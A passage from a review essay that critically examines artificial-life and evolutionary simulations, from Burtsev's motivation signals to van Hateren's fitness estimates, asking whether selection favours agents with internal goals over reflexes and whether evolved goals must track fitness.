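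His numbers do support him in the other direction, since CDT can't invade FDT in this game. A lone CDT agent among FDT agents would earn 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.3 per game, while the FDT agents earn 6.7 from one another. FDT agents in a CDT population do exactly as well as the CDT agents until FDT becomes common.

Topper's second game has no such threshold. Each agent faces a predictor instead of other agents. The predictor is right 99% of the time and puts 10,000 in a box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a separate sum of 1,000 behind. FDT agents leave the 1,000 and average 9,910, while CDT agents take both and average 1,100. An FDT agent has this advantage even when it is the only one, and FDT took over within 200 generations in a population that started as 100% CDT. Whether a decision theory can spread when it is rare thus depends on whether its advantage requires other agents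 to use it too.

Neither game tests whether selection favours goal pursuit over reflex, because CDT and FDT agents both maximise expected utility. The CDT agents in the first game always defect, so they could be counted as reflex creatures, but the game would still lack the important competitor, a creature with the FDT agents' rule wired in. In the first generation, that rule is simply to cooperate if the signal indicates the agent's own type and otherwise defect. Replacing the FDT agents with creatures that had this rule wired in would leave every payoff the same. FDT agents can revise the rule when the population changes, which might be an advantage, but the simulation doesn't reduce their payoffs to account for the calculation. If it did, and if it included the wired-in rival, it would be much closer to the contest between seekers and reflex creatures.

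### Making the model small enough to explain

A well-designed contest can still produce a result that is hard to explain. Seekers might lose because prediction does them more harm than good, or because evolution never found a good seeker. One way to find out is to simplify the model until a person can work through it by hand, then check whether the explanation also holds in the original. Ghouri, Barnes and Lewis (2020) did this for the river task in *A Minimal River Crossing Task to Aid the Explainability of Evolutionary Agents*. Barnes, Ghouri and Lewis (2021) extended the work in *Explaining Evolutionary Agent-Based Models via Principled Simplification*, asking when such explanations also hold in the original model.

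The minimal task is a row of five cells with Water at the left end, a Stone at the right end and the agent in the middle. The genome is two numbers, how many steps the agent takes to the right and how many it then takes to the left. Only 12 combinations are possible. The agent gains 10 points for building a bridge and loses 10 for drowning. In one version, it also loses 1 point for every step.

| Steps right, steps left | What happens | Fitness if steps are free | Fitness if each step costs 1 |
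|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Stays put | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | Drowns | −10 | −12 |
| 2, 0 | Reaches the Stone | 0 | −2 |
| 2, 3 | Stops one cell from the Water | 0 | −5 |
| 2, 4 | Builds the bridge | 10 | 4 |

When steps carry no penalty, every plan that avoids drowning but falls short of the bridge scores 0, so a population can drift among these plans until it finds one that works. When each step is penalized, fitness keeps falling until the last step before the bridge. The researchers call this a trap. In runs with a population of one, where a mutant replaced the current agent only if it scored at least as well, 92% found the bridge without the penalty and 10% with it.

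The task is so small that the second figure needs no simulation. All agents start at (0, 0), and because every plan in between scores worse, a lineage has to jump to (2, 4) in a single mutation. Each number has a 50% chance of changing, up or down with equal probability. It changes by 2 in 25% of cases and by 4 in 5%. The chance of the right jump is therefore

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25) × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.00078

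About half of all mutants are impossible plans, which the program draws again, so the chance is roughly 0.0015 per generation, or 14% over 100 generations. The simulations gave 10% with a population of one and 14% with a population of five. The runs that reached the bridge did so through one lucky mutation rather than gradual improvement.

The same reasoning explains the effect of random immigrants. A random plan has a 1 in 12 chance of being the right one. About 62% of runs should find the bridge despite the trap if immigrants make up a tenth of newcomers, and about 84% if they make up a fifth. The simulations gave 64% and 84%.

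The researchers then went back to a 19 by 19 grid and agents with neural networks, for 10,000 generations. There was one Stone and one Resource, on opposite sides of a river one cell wide. The trap appeared again with a population of one, as 31% of runs achieved the goal when movement carried no penalty and 10% when it did. Random immigrants no longer had the same effect. With a population of five and no movement penalty, 27% of runs succeeded without immigrants, 28% with a tenth, and 30% when every newcomer was random, so evolution did no better than guessing. Barnes and colleagues conclude from this one case, which they don't present as proof, that an explanation can carry over when it depends on the structure of the problem, such as the shape of the fitness landscape, but not when it depends on the size of the search space.

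But random immigrants clearly helped solitary agents in the River Crossing Dilemma. Those runs lasted 50 times as long, used populations of 25, and had an easy Resource on the near bank. Any of these differences might explain the contrast, and finding out which would require changing them one at a time.

The simplification also showed that a small detail matters, namely whether the program leaves an agent where it is or moves it at random when its network gives it nothing to approach. If every agent always moves, every failed agent receives the same total movement penalty, so no agent gains by staying still and the trap disappears. This happened in the 2020 experiments on the larger task, where agents had to move at every time-step. The trap returned in the 2021 experiments, where agents could stay still.

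A penalty for prediction could trap seekers in the same way. A half-evolved seeker is penalized for predictions that are still too poor to help it, so it scores worse than a creature that doesn't predict. Seekers might then fail to evolve in a field where a fully evolved seeker would beat every rival. This is the main reason to let each type evolve separately before the contest, at first without the penalty. A small version of the field with a few possible seekers and reflexes could show whether there is a trap and where it is. Finding out how often seekers take over, and how many runs it takes to be sure, would still require the full-sized model.

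## Simulations that compare agents with and without internal goals

The most direct way to test whether an internal goal helps is to evolve the same agent with and without one. Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001) did this in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, using two internal signals that they call motivations, one to find food and one to mate. Populations with the signals did better than populations without them. They conclude that purposeful behaviour can emerge through evolution and is more effective than simple reflexes. Whether the result shows that goals help depends on what the signals do inside an agent.

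### Hunger and readiness to mate

The world is a line of 900 cells, each with room for one agent. At every time-step, grass appears in each cell with probability P_g, and it lasts for 20 time-steps. An agent sees only its own cell and the two next to it. It can rest, move one cell left or right, jump five cells in a random direction, eat, or try to mate with the neighbour on either side.

Every action uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. If resting for one step uses 1 unit, eating uses 2, moving 4, and jumping or trying to mate 20. A patch of grass provides 200 units. Parents pass on 1,000 units to a child, which is the energy from five patches. Mating fails unless both neighbours try it in the same step, and the attempt uses 20 units either way. An agent that keeps trying to mate with an unresponsive neighbour therefore uses a patch's worth of energy every ten steps.

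The two motivations depend on the agent's energy R:

M_E = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0)

M_R = min(R/R₁, 1)

M_E is the motivation to find food, and M_R is the motivation to mate. R₀ is 10,000 units and R₁ is 5,000. An agent with 2,000 units has M_E = 0.8 and M_R = 0.4, while one with 8,000 units has M_E = 0.2 and M_R = 1.

Each agent's network has nine inputs. Three register grass in the visible cells, two register neighbours, two show how motivated those neighbours are to mate, and two carry the agent's own motivations. Every input connects directly to seven outputs, one per action, for a total of 63 weights. The agent performs the action with the highest output. A child inherits each weight from one parent or the other at random, plus a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. There is no fitness function, so agents reproduce whenever they manage to mate.

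Each run starts with 200 agents that have identical weights. Burtsev and colleagues chose these weights to produce three instincts: eat grass or step towards it, try to mate with any neighbour, and jump away when there are neighbours on both sides. The weights on inputs from an agent's own motivations start at zero, so hungry and well-fed agents behave alike at first, and any use of these inputs has to evolve.

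The table shows what happened at three levels of food. The second and third columns follow from the settings.

| P_g | Cells with grass if nobody eats | Energy in new grass per step | Signals on | Signals off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 | 1% | 90 | Dies out | Dies out |
| 1/200 | 10% | 900 | Survives | Dies out |
| 1/20 | 64% | 9,000 | Survives, larger population | Survives, smaller population |

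At the lowest grass level, 200 agents use at least 200 units per step even if they all rest, but the grass provides only 90. Most of them had to starve whatever they did, so this row is weak evidence about motivation. At the highest level, grass is so plentiful that agents can survive with crude rules. The signals made the difference between survival and extinction only at intermediate levels.

Burtsev and colleagues then worked out which rules the agents had evolved. Without the signals, an agent eats grass or moves towards it, tries to mate with any neighbour it sees, and rests if it sees nothing. The first two rules are instincts it started with, and the third is new. With the signals, the same three rules form the lower level of a two-level system, and the motivations form the upper level. When its energy is low, the agent looks for food or rests and does not try to mate. When its energy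 is high, it mostly tries to mate but sometimes eats.

A few weights are enough to produce this second level. Take these made-up sums for two of the outputs, where N is 1 if there is a neighbour and 0 if there isn't:

mate = N − M_E

rest = 0.5 × M_E

An agent with 2,000 units and a neighbour gets a sum of 0.2 for mating and 0.4 for resting, so it rests. With 8,000 units and a neighbour, it gets 0.8 for mating and 0.1 for resting, so it tries to mate. Without a neighbour, the sum for mating is negative and the agent rests.

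### A goal or a fuel gauge?

An agent with these weights has no record of what mating brings about. It works much like the creature with two smell sensors whose hunger signal strengthened or weakened its turning. Both motivations depend only on R, so what the agent receives is a reading of its own energy. If an output has weight a on M_E and weight b on M_R, then for any agent below 5,000 units the two signals together contribute

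a × M_E + b × M_R = a + (2b − a) × R/10,000

This is a constant plus a multiple of the energy level, so an ordinary energy gauge and an input that is always 1 would give the network the same options. The signals give it more options only because M_R stops rising at 5,000 units, which lets an agent respond to energy differently above and below that point.

The devaluation test would show the difference between hunger and a goal. If grass began to drain energy, a goal-directed agent that could notice the change should stop eating it. The agents with motivations would probably keep eating it, because eating would lower R, which would raise M_E, and a high M_E makes an agent concentrate on food. Their weights are fixed for life, so they would go on eating until they died.

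Three further conditions would help to separate the effect of goals from the effect of sensing one's own energy:

1. Replace the two motivations with a plain energy reading and a constant. If the population does equally well, the formulas for motivation were unnecessary.
2. Give each agent the motivation values of another agent chosen at random. If this helps as much as the real signals, the benefit comes from having extra inputs and not from what they carry.
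3. Give all agents the energy reading, then set seekers against reflex creatures. Any advantage that the seekers have would be evidence for goals, since both types can sense their own energy.

The experiment may also have removed more than the agents' own motivations. Burtsev and colleagues switched the signals off through a "special choice of parameters" for M_E and M_R, but they don't give the values. If they fixed M_R for every agent, agents could also no longer see which neighbours were ready to mate. Failed mating attempts could then explain some of the difference between the populations. A better control would leave the neighbours' signals on.

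Burtsev and colleagues ran the two kinds of population separately and compared their sizes. But a type that sustains a larger population by itself may still lose in a mixed one, as in the invented field of seekers and copiers. They also show example runs without reporting the total number, so it is hard to know how reliably the signals save a population at the middle level of food.

In the populations that had the signals, all agents began by ignoring their motivations. Mutation produced agents that responded to them, and these in effect competed with the others until their way of responding became typical. Random drift would also have moved the weights away from zero, but it is unlikely to have produced agents that stop mating when they are short of energy. This is reasonable evidence that selection favours sensitivity to hunger. It is much weaker evidence that selection favours acting on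 an expected outcome, since none of the agents formed expectations.

### Remembering what is out of sight

There is more reason to say an agent has a goal if it can pursue something it no longer senses. Watson (2005), in *The elementary nature of purposive behavior*, evolved agents that had to do this. They lived on a 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges joined up, among 30 containers that held either benefit or harm. An agent could sense a container's contents only briefly and from a distance, so it needed memory to choose well once it was next to the container. The weights of the agents' networks and the numbers of sensory, hidden and memory units all evolved. The 20% of agents with the most net benefit became the parents of the next generation.

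Watson distinguishes three levels of purpose, each with stricter criteria than the one before:

- Behaviour is purposive if it reaches the same end from different situations, continues until it gets there, and takes an efficient route.
- It shows weak intentionality if the agent would also act differently in the same situation when its internal state was different.
- It shows strong intentionality if that difference in internal state concerns the goal itself, such as a memory of where the goal is.

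The test for strong intentionality comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget. At about eight months, infants begin to search under a cloth for an object they saw someone hide there. They might just like the cloth, so the tester also checks that they leave it alone when nothing is underneath. In Watson's world, an agent should likewise approach a container because it remembers a benefit inside, not because it is drawn to containers.

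By generation 300, all selected agents were purposive. By generation 4,000, 90% passed a test based on Piaget's criteria, and in an additional test, 67% of these agents behaved as if their approach was about the contents of the container. More than half of the successful agents had only one hidden unit and one memory unit. Watson argues from this that purpose and intention need very little neural structure.

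The first of these results is the least informative. An agent that collects a lot of benefit from random starting points must reach benefit from many directions and fairly efficiently, so selecting for high scores comes close to selecting for Watson's criteria of purpose. The creature with two smell sensors also meets these criteria. Watson excludes things like the ball in the bowl by requiring that the behaviour depend on a disposition of the individual, but a reflex is also such a disposition.

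The memory test is harder. The creature with two smell sensors would fail it because it has no information to act on once the smell is gone. An agent with a single memory unit could pass if the unit worked as a switch, turning on when the agent senses a benefit and off when it senses harm. The agent would approach the nearest container while the switch is on. Its behavior would then depend on what it has found out about the container, which Burtsev's agents can't manage with their motivations.

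Even so, the switch contains no expectation about what entering the container will do. None of Watson's criteria requires an agent to stay away once the benefit becomes harmful, so an agent could meet them all and still fail the devaluation test. An infant who lifts the cloth probably has many abilities that the switch lacks, and a test designed for infants doesn't have to check for them.

Watson also argues that the agents' purposes are their own because they evolved rather than being programmed. Evolution does explain where the weights came from, but Watson decided that net benefit would determine which agents reproduced, and he designed a world in which memory was useful. Being a product of selection doesn't make a switch a goal, just as it didn't give the creature with two smell sensors a goal.

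Watson's design tests selection better than Burtsev's in one respect, because the number of memory units could mutate and agents with more memory could compete with agents that had less. The winners had memory, but Watson had designed the world so that agents needed it.

### Several needs and no decision-maker

If flexible behaviour required goals, agents without them should struggle when they have several needs at once. Seth (1998) studied this problem in *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection*, using a simulated animal that needs food and water and has to avoid traps. The animal has no mechanism that compares options like "find food" and "avoid danger" and picks one, though many models of such behaviour do.

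The animal has a wheel on each side and two batteries, one refilled by food and one by water. Each battery holds up to 200 units and loses one per time-step. The animal dies when both batteries are empty or when it touches one of nine traps. Each side has three sensors, for food, water and traps, and each sensor has three direct links to the wheel on the same side. The links don't pass through neurons or connect to each other. All the links are always active, and the sum of their outputs sets the wheel's speed.

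The shape of each link evolves, and so does the effect of one of the batteries on it. One part of that effect multiplies the link's output by

1 + α × (B − 100)/100

where B is the battery level and α is an inherited number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a full battery doubles the output and an empty battery silences the link. Fitness is the average level of the two batteries over a life of up to 800 steps, and in a population of 100, Seth found that fit individuals consistently evolved in about 200 generations.

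Seth then put evolved animals into situations designed to test how well they coordinated their behaviour:

- When he placed an animal between three items of food and three of water, it collected all the food first and then all the water, instead of wavering between them.
- When a trap suddenly appeared on its way to food, it steered around the trap and still reached the food. Animals with low batteries hit the trap more often, as if hunger made them reckless.
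- On the way to water, it made a detour for extra food nearby but ignored food that was too far away.
- When food and water were equally distant, it went to the one it needed more. If that one was much farther away, it went to the other.

Nothing inside the animal corresponds to the goal of getting food, although an observer could easily explain its behavior by saying that it weighs its goals against one another. The links from its food sensors evolved to depend on the water battery as well as the food battery, and even the links from its trap sensors depend on battery levels.

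Seth's model is much like that of Burtsev and colleagues, although their conclusions sound like opposites. In both models, the agent's energy level changes how strongly it responds to what it senses. Burtsev and colleagues call the energy signals motivations and the resulting behaviour purposeful, while Seth emphasises that nothing in his animal selects an action. Their results are compatible, since both suggest that a creature with several needs benefits from sensing its own state, and neither model contains an agent that acts on an outcome it expects.

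Seth's experiment shows that such links can be enough in this world. He did not evolve an agent with explicit goals for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that the links work better. He says he isn't presenting the model as the best way to control an agent.

Later models give another reason to be cautious about inferring goals from choices. Animals often divide their choices between two options in proportion to the rewards from each, a pattern called the matching law. This can look irrational, since an animal could often get more by always taking the better option. In the supplement to *The ecology of action selection*, Seth (2007) describes evolving foragers either alone or in groups of three, then testing them alone on a choice between two kinds of food. He concludes that adaptation to competition for food can account for the matching law. A researcher who saw only the solitary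 test might conclude that an animal was pursuing food badly, when its behaviour had evolved under competition.

### Tens of thousands of agents and no reward

Seth's world was tiny, and more complex behaviour might still require goals. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes much larger simulations at Harvard's Kempner Institute, in which agents evolve without any explicit goal or reward signal. The post shows 10,000 agents on a grid of 1024 by 1024 cells. In the underlying paper, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), runs on a grid of that size began with 32,768 agents, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000.

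The agents need water, energy and biomass. Each has its own neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory. An agent that has collected enough resources can copy itself, with small random changes to the weights. Every agent senses its own age, health and resources, and the resources in its cell. Bejjani and colleagues also gave some populations a compass, and some both a compass and a view of the 7 by 7 patch around them.

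One of the worlds is a beach with water on one side and land on the other. In a typical run on a 256 by 256 grid, the agents had no compass. They wandered onto the land, failed to find their way back, and died there. Their bodies left biomass on the land, so less and less remained in the water for the others. By step 125,000 almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

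A run with a compass started the same way, but at around step 150,000 some agents began to travel inland, eat the biomass and return to the water, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population remained largely stable until the run ended at step 2,000,000. Mining counts as present when the biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. It evolved in every compass population on grids of 256 by 256 and larger, with four runs at each size. On smaller grids it evolved less consistently, and populations were more likely to die out first.

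A simple rule could produce these expeditions, even though they look planned: walk inland when water reserves are high, and towards the sea when they are low. The results on other terrains fit this explanation. On an island, or on a strip of land with water on either side, an agent can always get back to water by walking straight east or west, and populations with a compass adapted easily. Around a lake or a channel, no equally simple rule works, and some of these populations died out. Bejjani and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

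Vision also improved foraging. Agents that could see moved less and ate more, and their populations were larger and steadier. These agents attacked relatively rarely, but about 75% of their attacks killed another agent.

As with Pichler and Cañamero's agents, the absence of a reward signal doesn't settle whether these agents had goals. The experiments also don't compare agents with and without internal signals, because every agent could sense its own resources. It would be useful to remove that sense from some populations. If mining depends on noticing low water, a compass alone should help them little. Distinguishing simple rules from goals would require a further test, such as moving the sea to the other side and seeing whether an agent changes its route within its lifetime.

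### A reasoning system among neural networks

Researchers can read an agent's goals directly in the non-axiomatic reasoning system (NARS), whereas in the experiments so far they have had to argue about whether anything inside an agent counts as a goal. NARS stores beliefs and goals as symbolic statements. For example, it can store the belief that a door is open and the goal that the door be shut. Each statement has one number for the share of the evidence that supports it and another for the amount of evidence.

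Hahm (2025), in *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, evolved NARS and two kinds of neural network to control simulated robots that had to find food and reproduce. The simpler kind of network calculated its activity afresh at every step, while the other kept a changing internal voltage from one step to the next. Hahm tested each kind with and without learning during the robot's life. With learning, the simpler kind did better than all the other methods, including NARS.

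This comparison between agents with and without goals is unfair. Hahm tested NARS only without learning, so the system with explicit goals could not learn during its life what its actions led to. Learning this should be one of the main advantages of having goals. The winning network, however, could adjust its connections during its life. A fairer test would compare NARS with networks that cannot learn, and then allow learning in both.

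The robots' sensory input also favoured the networks, because it consists of numbers, such as the distance to food, and Hahm notes that NARS has difficulty with numerical input. The two kinds of mind also have different genetic encodings, so mutations may have let evolution explore one more easily than the other. If NARS does worse under these conditions, its goals may not be the reason.

Hahm's fitness formula complicates matters further:

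F = B × L × (food eaten/100) × (1 + offspring)

B is the robot's distance from its birthplace divided by 20 metres, capped at 1. L measures how much of its life the robot spends looking at food, with more credit for closer food. A robot that ends up 20 metres away, has L = 0.3, eats 200 units of food and has two offspring scores 1 × 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 1.8. An otherwise identical robot that ends up only 5 metres away scores 0.45, even though it has just as many offspring.

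This score matters because robots can reproduce by themselves, but the program also creates new ones. It bases some on past robots with high scores and others on robots that behaved unusually. At best, the robots' own reproduction maintained nearly half the population. Success in these experiments therefore reflects both reproduction and Hahm's judgement about which behaviours should help.

NARS could still be useful for comparing agents with and without internal goals, because a researcher could delete a goal from its memory, or change a belief about what an action does, and check whether the agent acts differently. Hahm's experiments at least show that NARS can evolve in a simulated ecosystem, which he reports as a first.

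The table compares the designs. In all of them, the researchers either chose the form of the internal signals or goals in advance or left them out. Other simulations let the rewards themselves evolve.

| Study | What varied | Did the types compete? | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtsev and colleagues | Motivation signals on or off, at three levels of food | Not between populations; within those with signals, agents varied in how they used them | Populations with signals, at the two higher levels of food |
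| Watson | Weights and number of sensory, hidden and memory units | Yes, as variation within a population | Agents with memory, in a world that required it |
| Seth | Shape of direct links and the effect of batteries on them | Only with other agents of the same design | No rival with explicit goals |
| Bejjani and colleagues | Compass, vision, terrain and size of the world | Not between populations with different senses | Populations with richer senses, most consistently in large worlds |
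| Hahm | Kind of mind, learning, body and environment | He compared results across set-ups | Simple networks with learning; NARS had no learning |

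## Simulations in which the goals themselves evolve

Burtsev and colleagues wrote the formulas for their agents' motivations, so evolution determined only how the agents responded to them. In a two-level design, evolution also shapes the motivations. Offspring inherit a way of judging situations, and during its life each agent learns or chooses actions that lead to situations it judges to be good. Selection acts on this way of judging only through the behaviour it produces. An agent that favours situations that don't help it reproduce may learn to reach them very efficiently, but it leaves few offspring, so its way of judging becomes rarer.

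Any useful learning requires some inherited judgement. An animal that felt no pain, hunger or pleasure could still notice the results of its actions, but it would have no way to judge one result better than another.

### Learning from an inherited judgement

Ackley and Littman (1991) built the classic model of this kind to find out whether agents could learn when natural selection was the only feedback from outside. Each agent has two neural networks:

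- The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a single number, which stands for how good the situation is. The agent inherits its weights, and they stay the same for life.
- The action network chooses the agent's moves. The agent inherits only its starting weights, and learning then changes them.

An agent's evaluation network might give open ground a value of 0.2 and a spot beside a plant 0.6 (the numbers are illustrative). When the agent happens to step towards a plant, its evaluation rises, and learning makes it more likely to repeat that move in the same situation. An agent that inherits the opposite evaluations learns just as well, but it learns to avoid plants and starves.

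Ackley and Littman compared this combination with evolution alone, learning alone, agents with fixed networks and agents that moved at random. Populations with both evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them. The comparison with learning alone is the most relevant to goals, because those agents could also learn but selection had not shaped what they learned to pursue. The comparison with evolution alone tests whether it helps to adjust inherited behaviour during life.

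One well-adapted population eventually died out when the simulation was run far beyond its original time limit. A population can therefore survive for a very long time with goals that later contribute to its extinction, or at least don't prevent it. Good inherited behaviour can also hide a bad goal. If agents are born with an action network that already makes them approach plants, mutations in the evaluation network do little harm until the agents have to learn something new, so selection hardly removes these mutations before then.

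It is less clear that these agents act for the sake of an outcome. The evaluation network trains the action network but doesn't help choose moves. If an agent's own evaluation of plants turned negative, the agent would keep approaching them until a few approaches had trained it to stop. The rats in the devaluation experiment, by contrast, pressed the lever less before pressing had brought them anything bad. By that standard, Ackley and Littman's agents inherit a goal but pursue it through habits.

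### A liking for the better action

*The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (Korb and Brumley, 2015) tests an explanation by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels for why evolution would give an agent likes and dislikes instead of a single wish for offspring. In their account, an agent that could perfectly predict how many offspring each action would bring would need no other preference. Real agents predict badly, so evolution adds a liking for some actions (a utility) to make up for the errors.

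In the model, an agent chooses between action A and its alternative. A really leads to reproduction with probability p and the alternative with probability q, while the agent believes the probabilities are p′ and q′. It inherits a liking y for A, and chooses A if

p′ − q′ + y > 0

Suppose action A works 20% of the time and the alternative 15%, but the agent believes the rates are 14% and 18%. If it relied only on its predictions, it would choose the worse action, since 0.14 − 0.18 = −0.04. A liking for A of exactly 0.09 would raise this to the true difference of 0.05. Samuelson and Swinkels expect evolution to produce utilities that correct for mistaken beliefs in this way.

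Some economists conclude from this theory that how much we like an action is unrelated to how much it contributes to fitness, since the liking reflects only our ignorance. Korb and Brumley accept the theory but reject this conclusion, because if agents systematically underestimate the benefits of good actions, those are the actions that will need a positive utility. They also suspect that feelings evolved before prediction, in which case feelings alone first had to steer animals towards fit actions.

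Their simulated agents live on a grid of 41 by 41 cells and place their offspring in neighbouring cells. Offspring inherit y, p′ and q′, with mutations in whichever of these the researchers allow to evolve. In the first experiment, only utility evolved. Depending on the settings, the correlation between an agent's utility for A and its number of offspring was negative (−0.0125), close to zero or positive (0.012). These results refute the claim that there can never be a correlation, but the correlations are tiny. One of 0.012 accounts for about 0.014 per cent of the variation in offspring. The positive correlation also fits the theory less well than Korb and Brumley suggest. In that setting the agents underestimated both actions by 0.01, so they had the difference between the actions right and there was no error for utility to compensate for.

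The second experiment varied the order in which utility and prediction began to evolve. The table gives the average utility for A after 501 time-steps, over 30 runs of each kind.

| What evolved | A underestimated at first | Accurate at first | A overestimated at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Utility, with prediction from step 150 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both from the start | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
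| Prediction, with utility from step 150 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Utilities were higher when they evolved first and when agents began by underestimating A, as Korb and Brumley had predicted. But the agents in the middle of the top row still evolved a liking of 0.74, even though they predicted accurately throughout and the gap was therefore zero. The decision rule uses only the sign of the sum, so once y is large enough to make an agent choose A, a larger y changes nothing. Selection produced a preference for the better action by removing agents whose y fell too low, but it did not limit how far mutation could raise y.

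This utility is also a liking for the action rather than its result, because the agent gets y whether or not A succeeds. If A stopped leading to reproduction, the agent would keep choosing it. Korb and Brumley did not compare these agents' offspring counts with those of agents without utilities, so the experiment shows which likings can evolve but not whether having them is an advantage.

### Rewards that parents revise

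*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes a simulation in which parents pass on what they have learned about their own rewards. The creatures, called Ents, live in a world 20 metres square, where they eat plants and sometimes one another, and can groom, pick up coins or give each other food. They learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to increase a reward. The reward has several components, each weighted by a coefficient. For each component, a young Ent inherits from its mother the coefficient and an expectation of how much reward the component will bring over time. When it becomes a parent, it passes on versions of both that it has updated from its own experience.

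The Ents came to value different things without anyone rewriting their rewards or rewarding them for surviving. The population gave up a behaviour that the initial rewards encouraged but that turned out to be harmful, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items that Bailey added to the world.

Because this inheritance is Lamarckian, the change could have come from the deaths of Ents with harmful rewards, from survivors revising their rewards before passing them on, or from both. Comparing the Ents with a population whose rewards never change would measure the benefit of revising them. Measuring how much selection contributed would require a population in which the coefficients change only by random mutation.

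A sensible reward can also mislead. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied agents that had no task except to survive in their environment. When the agents learned from rewards for gaining energy, they lost interest in mating. A separate reward for mating fixed the problem. Energy is a good proxy for fitness as long as agents use it to produce offspring, but an agent rewarded only for gaining energy has no reason to use it on mating.

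Bailey points out that a large reward for each surviving offspring would come too rarely to guide an animal's learning. The animal would have to feed itself, avoid danger and find a mate, perhaps many times over, before it got any sign that it was doing well. It can learn from food and warmth within minutes. An evolved goal therefore has to be something an agent can detect often enough to learn from, which is seldom true of fitness itself.

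### Can an agent have fitness as its goal?

Van Hateren (2013) makes the strongest case that evolved goals must match fitness, in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*. In his model, an organism estimates its own fitness (the number of offspring it can expect) and varies more when the estimate is low. Cells under stress do something similar when they raise their mutation rates.

Each organism has a type h, which is a position on a line. The best position, E, drifts unpredictably. Fitness falls with the distance from E and with the total number of organisms, N:

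f = 3 × exp(−(h − E)²/50) × exp(−N/10,000)

Offspring land at a random distance from their parent's position, in either direction with equal probability. The standard deviation of this step is λ. In the ordinary population λ is fixed, and in the other it depends on the organism's estimate f̂ of its fitness:

λ = 3.6/(f̂ + 0.1)

If we ignore crowding, an organism at the best position has a fitness of 3, so λ is about 1.2 and its offspring stay close by. An organism 10 units away has a fitness of 0.41 and a λ of 7.1, and each of its offspring has a 22% chance of landing within 5 units of the best position. With λ fixed at 2, which van Hateren found to be close to the best fixed value, the chance would be 0.6%. Many of the widely scattered offspring land in even worse places, but they had poor prospects anyway, and the few that land near the best position can multiply quickly.

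He then let the two kinds compete for limited space in 100 simulations with different fixed values of λ. The organisms that used the estimate increased relative to the others in every simulation. They also did so in a second version of the model, in which an organism varies its behaviour during life, and in a third, in which it estimates the fitness effects of possible behaviours before carrying one out.

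Heritable types compete here, unlike in most of the earlier experiments. But the winners had an estimate of fitness that the losers lacked. In the simulations this estimate equals true fitness and takes no energy to produce. Small errors, such as misjudging a position by one unit, made little difference. A real animal's estimate would be rough and would take energy to produce, so it might do much less well.

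In the first two versions, the estimate is also an unusual kind of goal, because it controls how much an organism varies but not in which direction. The organism behaves like someone who changes jobs whenever they are miserable, without knowing which job would be better. It doesn't predict what any particular action will achieve. The third version is closer to the seeker because the organism evaluates a behaviour before performing it.

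### Are other goals unstable?

An organism could regulate its variation by something other than fitness. Van Hateren shows this with equally fit types, giving one in every four a low mutation rate and the rest a high one. He imagines that the low-mutation types are slightly larger. Within ten lifetimes the population became concentrated in those types, because lineages leave them more slowly. Size became an implicit goal in his sense, even though it contributed nothing to fitness.

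He argues that such a goal can't last, because lineages that spend no resources on it will do better. In that simulation, however, the goal used no resources and there was no rival lineage, so it tests only whether the goal lasts, not the reason he gives. Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, goes further and argues that unless something shields the goal from change, it will turn into an estimate of fitness "gradually, but inevitably". He expects this to happen faster in intelligent agents, because to be intelligent they must be able to keep revising their sub-goals.

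This pressure has much less effect in small populations than in large ones. Suppose a population has a proxy goal, and one mutant has a goal slightly closer to fitness, which gives it 1% more offspring. By the approximation used earlier for a single mutant, its descendants take over a population of 25, the size used in the river-crossing study, in 5.0% of cases, compared with 4% for a mutant with no advantage. In a population of 10,000, they take over in 2% of cases, compared with 0.01% for a mutant with no advantage, so selection would refine goals much further. If the better goal also needs a bigger brain that reduces offspring by 2%, selection favors the proxy in a population of any size.

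Selection also can't favor one goal over another when both lead to the same actions, as with the two possible goals in the maze with red doors. In a forest where everything sweet is nourishing, a taste for sweetness can by chance replace a desire for nourishment. When something sweet but not nourishing appears, there may be no animals left that want nourishment.

The simulations fit this weaker view better than the strong one. Selection kept Korb and Brumley's utilities on the right side of a threshold but did not otherwise shape them. Energy was a bad enough goal for Griffioen's agents that one would expect selection to act against it, but the agents got a better goal because the researchers added it. Ackley and Littman's population may not have had enough time, since a lineage can go extinct before its goals improve. None of this refutes van Hateren, who concedes that estimates of fitness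 need only be "good enough" and that sub-goals do not always serve true fitness. But with those concessions, his claim allows for most of the proxy goals that animals have. It rules out only a goal that persistently reduces reproduction in a population that contains better alternatives, which ordinary selection also rules out.

### Adapting quickly to the wrong target

An agent that learns well reaches its goal sooner, which can harm as well as help it if the goal is wrong. Lo and Zhao (2026) analyze this mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, everyone in a generation meets the same one of two conditions, which we can call wet and dry years. Only those who chose action a have offspring in a wet year, and only those who chose b have offspring in a dry year. They must choose before knowing which it will be. Wet years have probability p, and members of a lineage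 inherit a probability f of choosing a.

The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has f = p, so if 60% of years are wet, 60% of its members choose a. An individual expects more offspring if it always chooses a, but a lineage in which every member does so dies out in the first dry year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Even maximizing expected offspring is therefore only a proxy goal here. This is a difficulty for the idea that a goal matching expected reproduction must be stable, although van Hateren's own organisms avoid it because they can sense the state of their environment.

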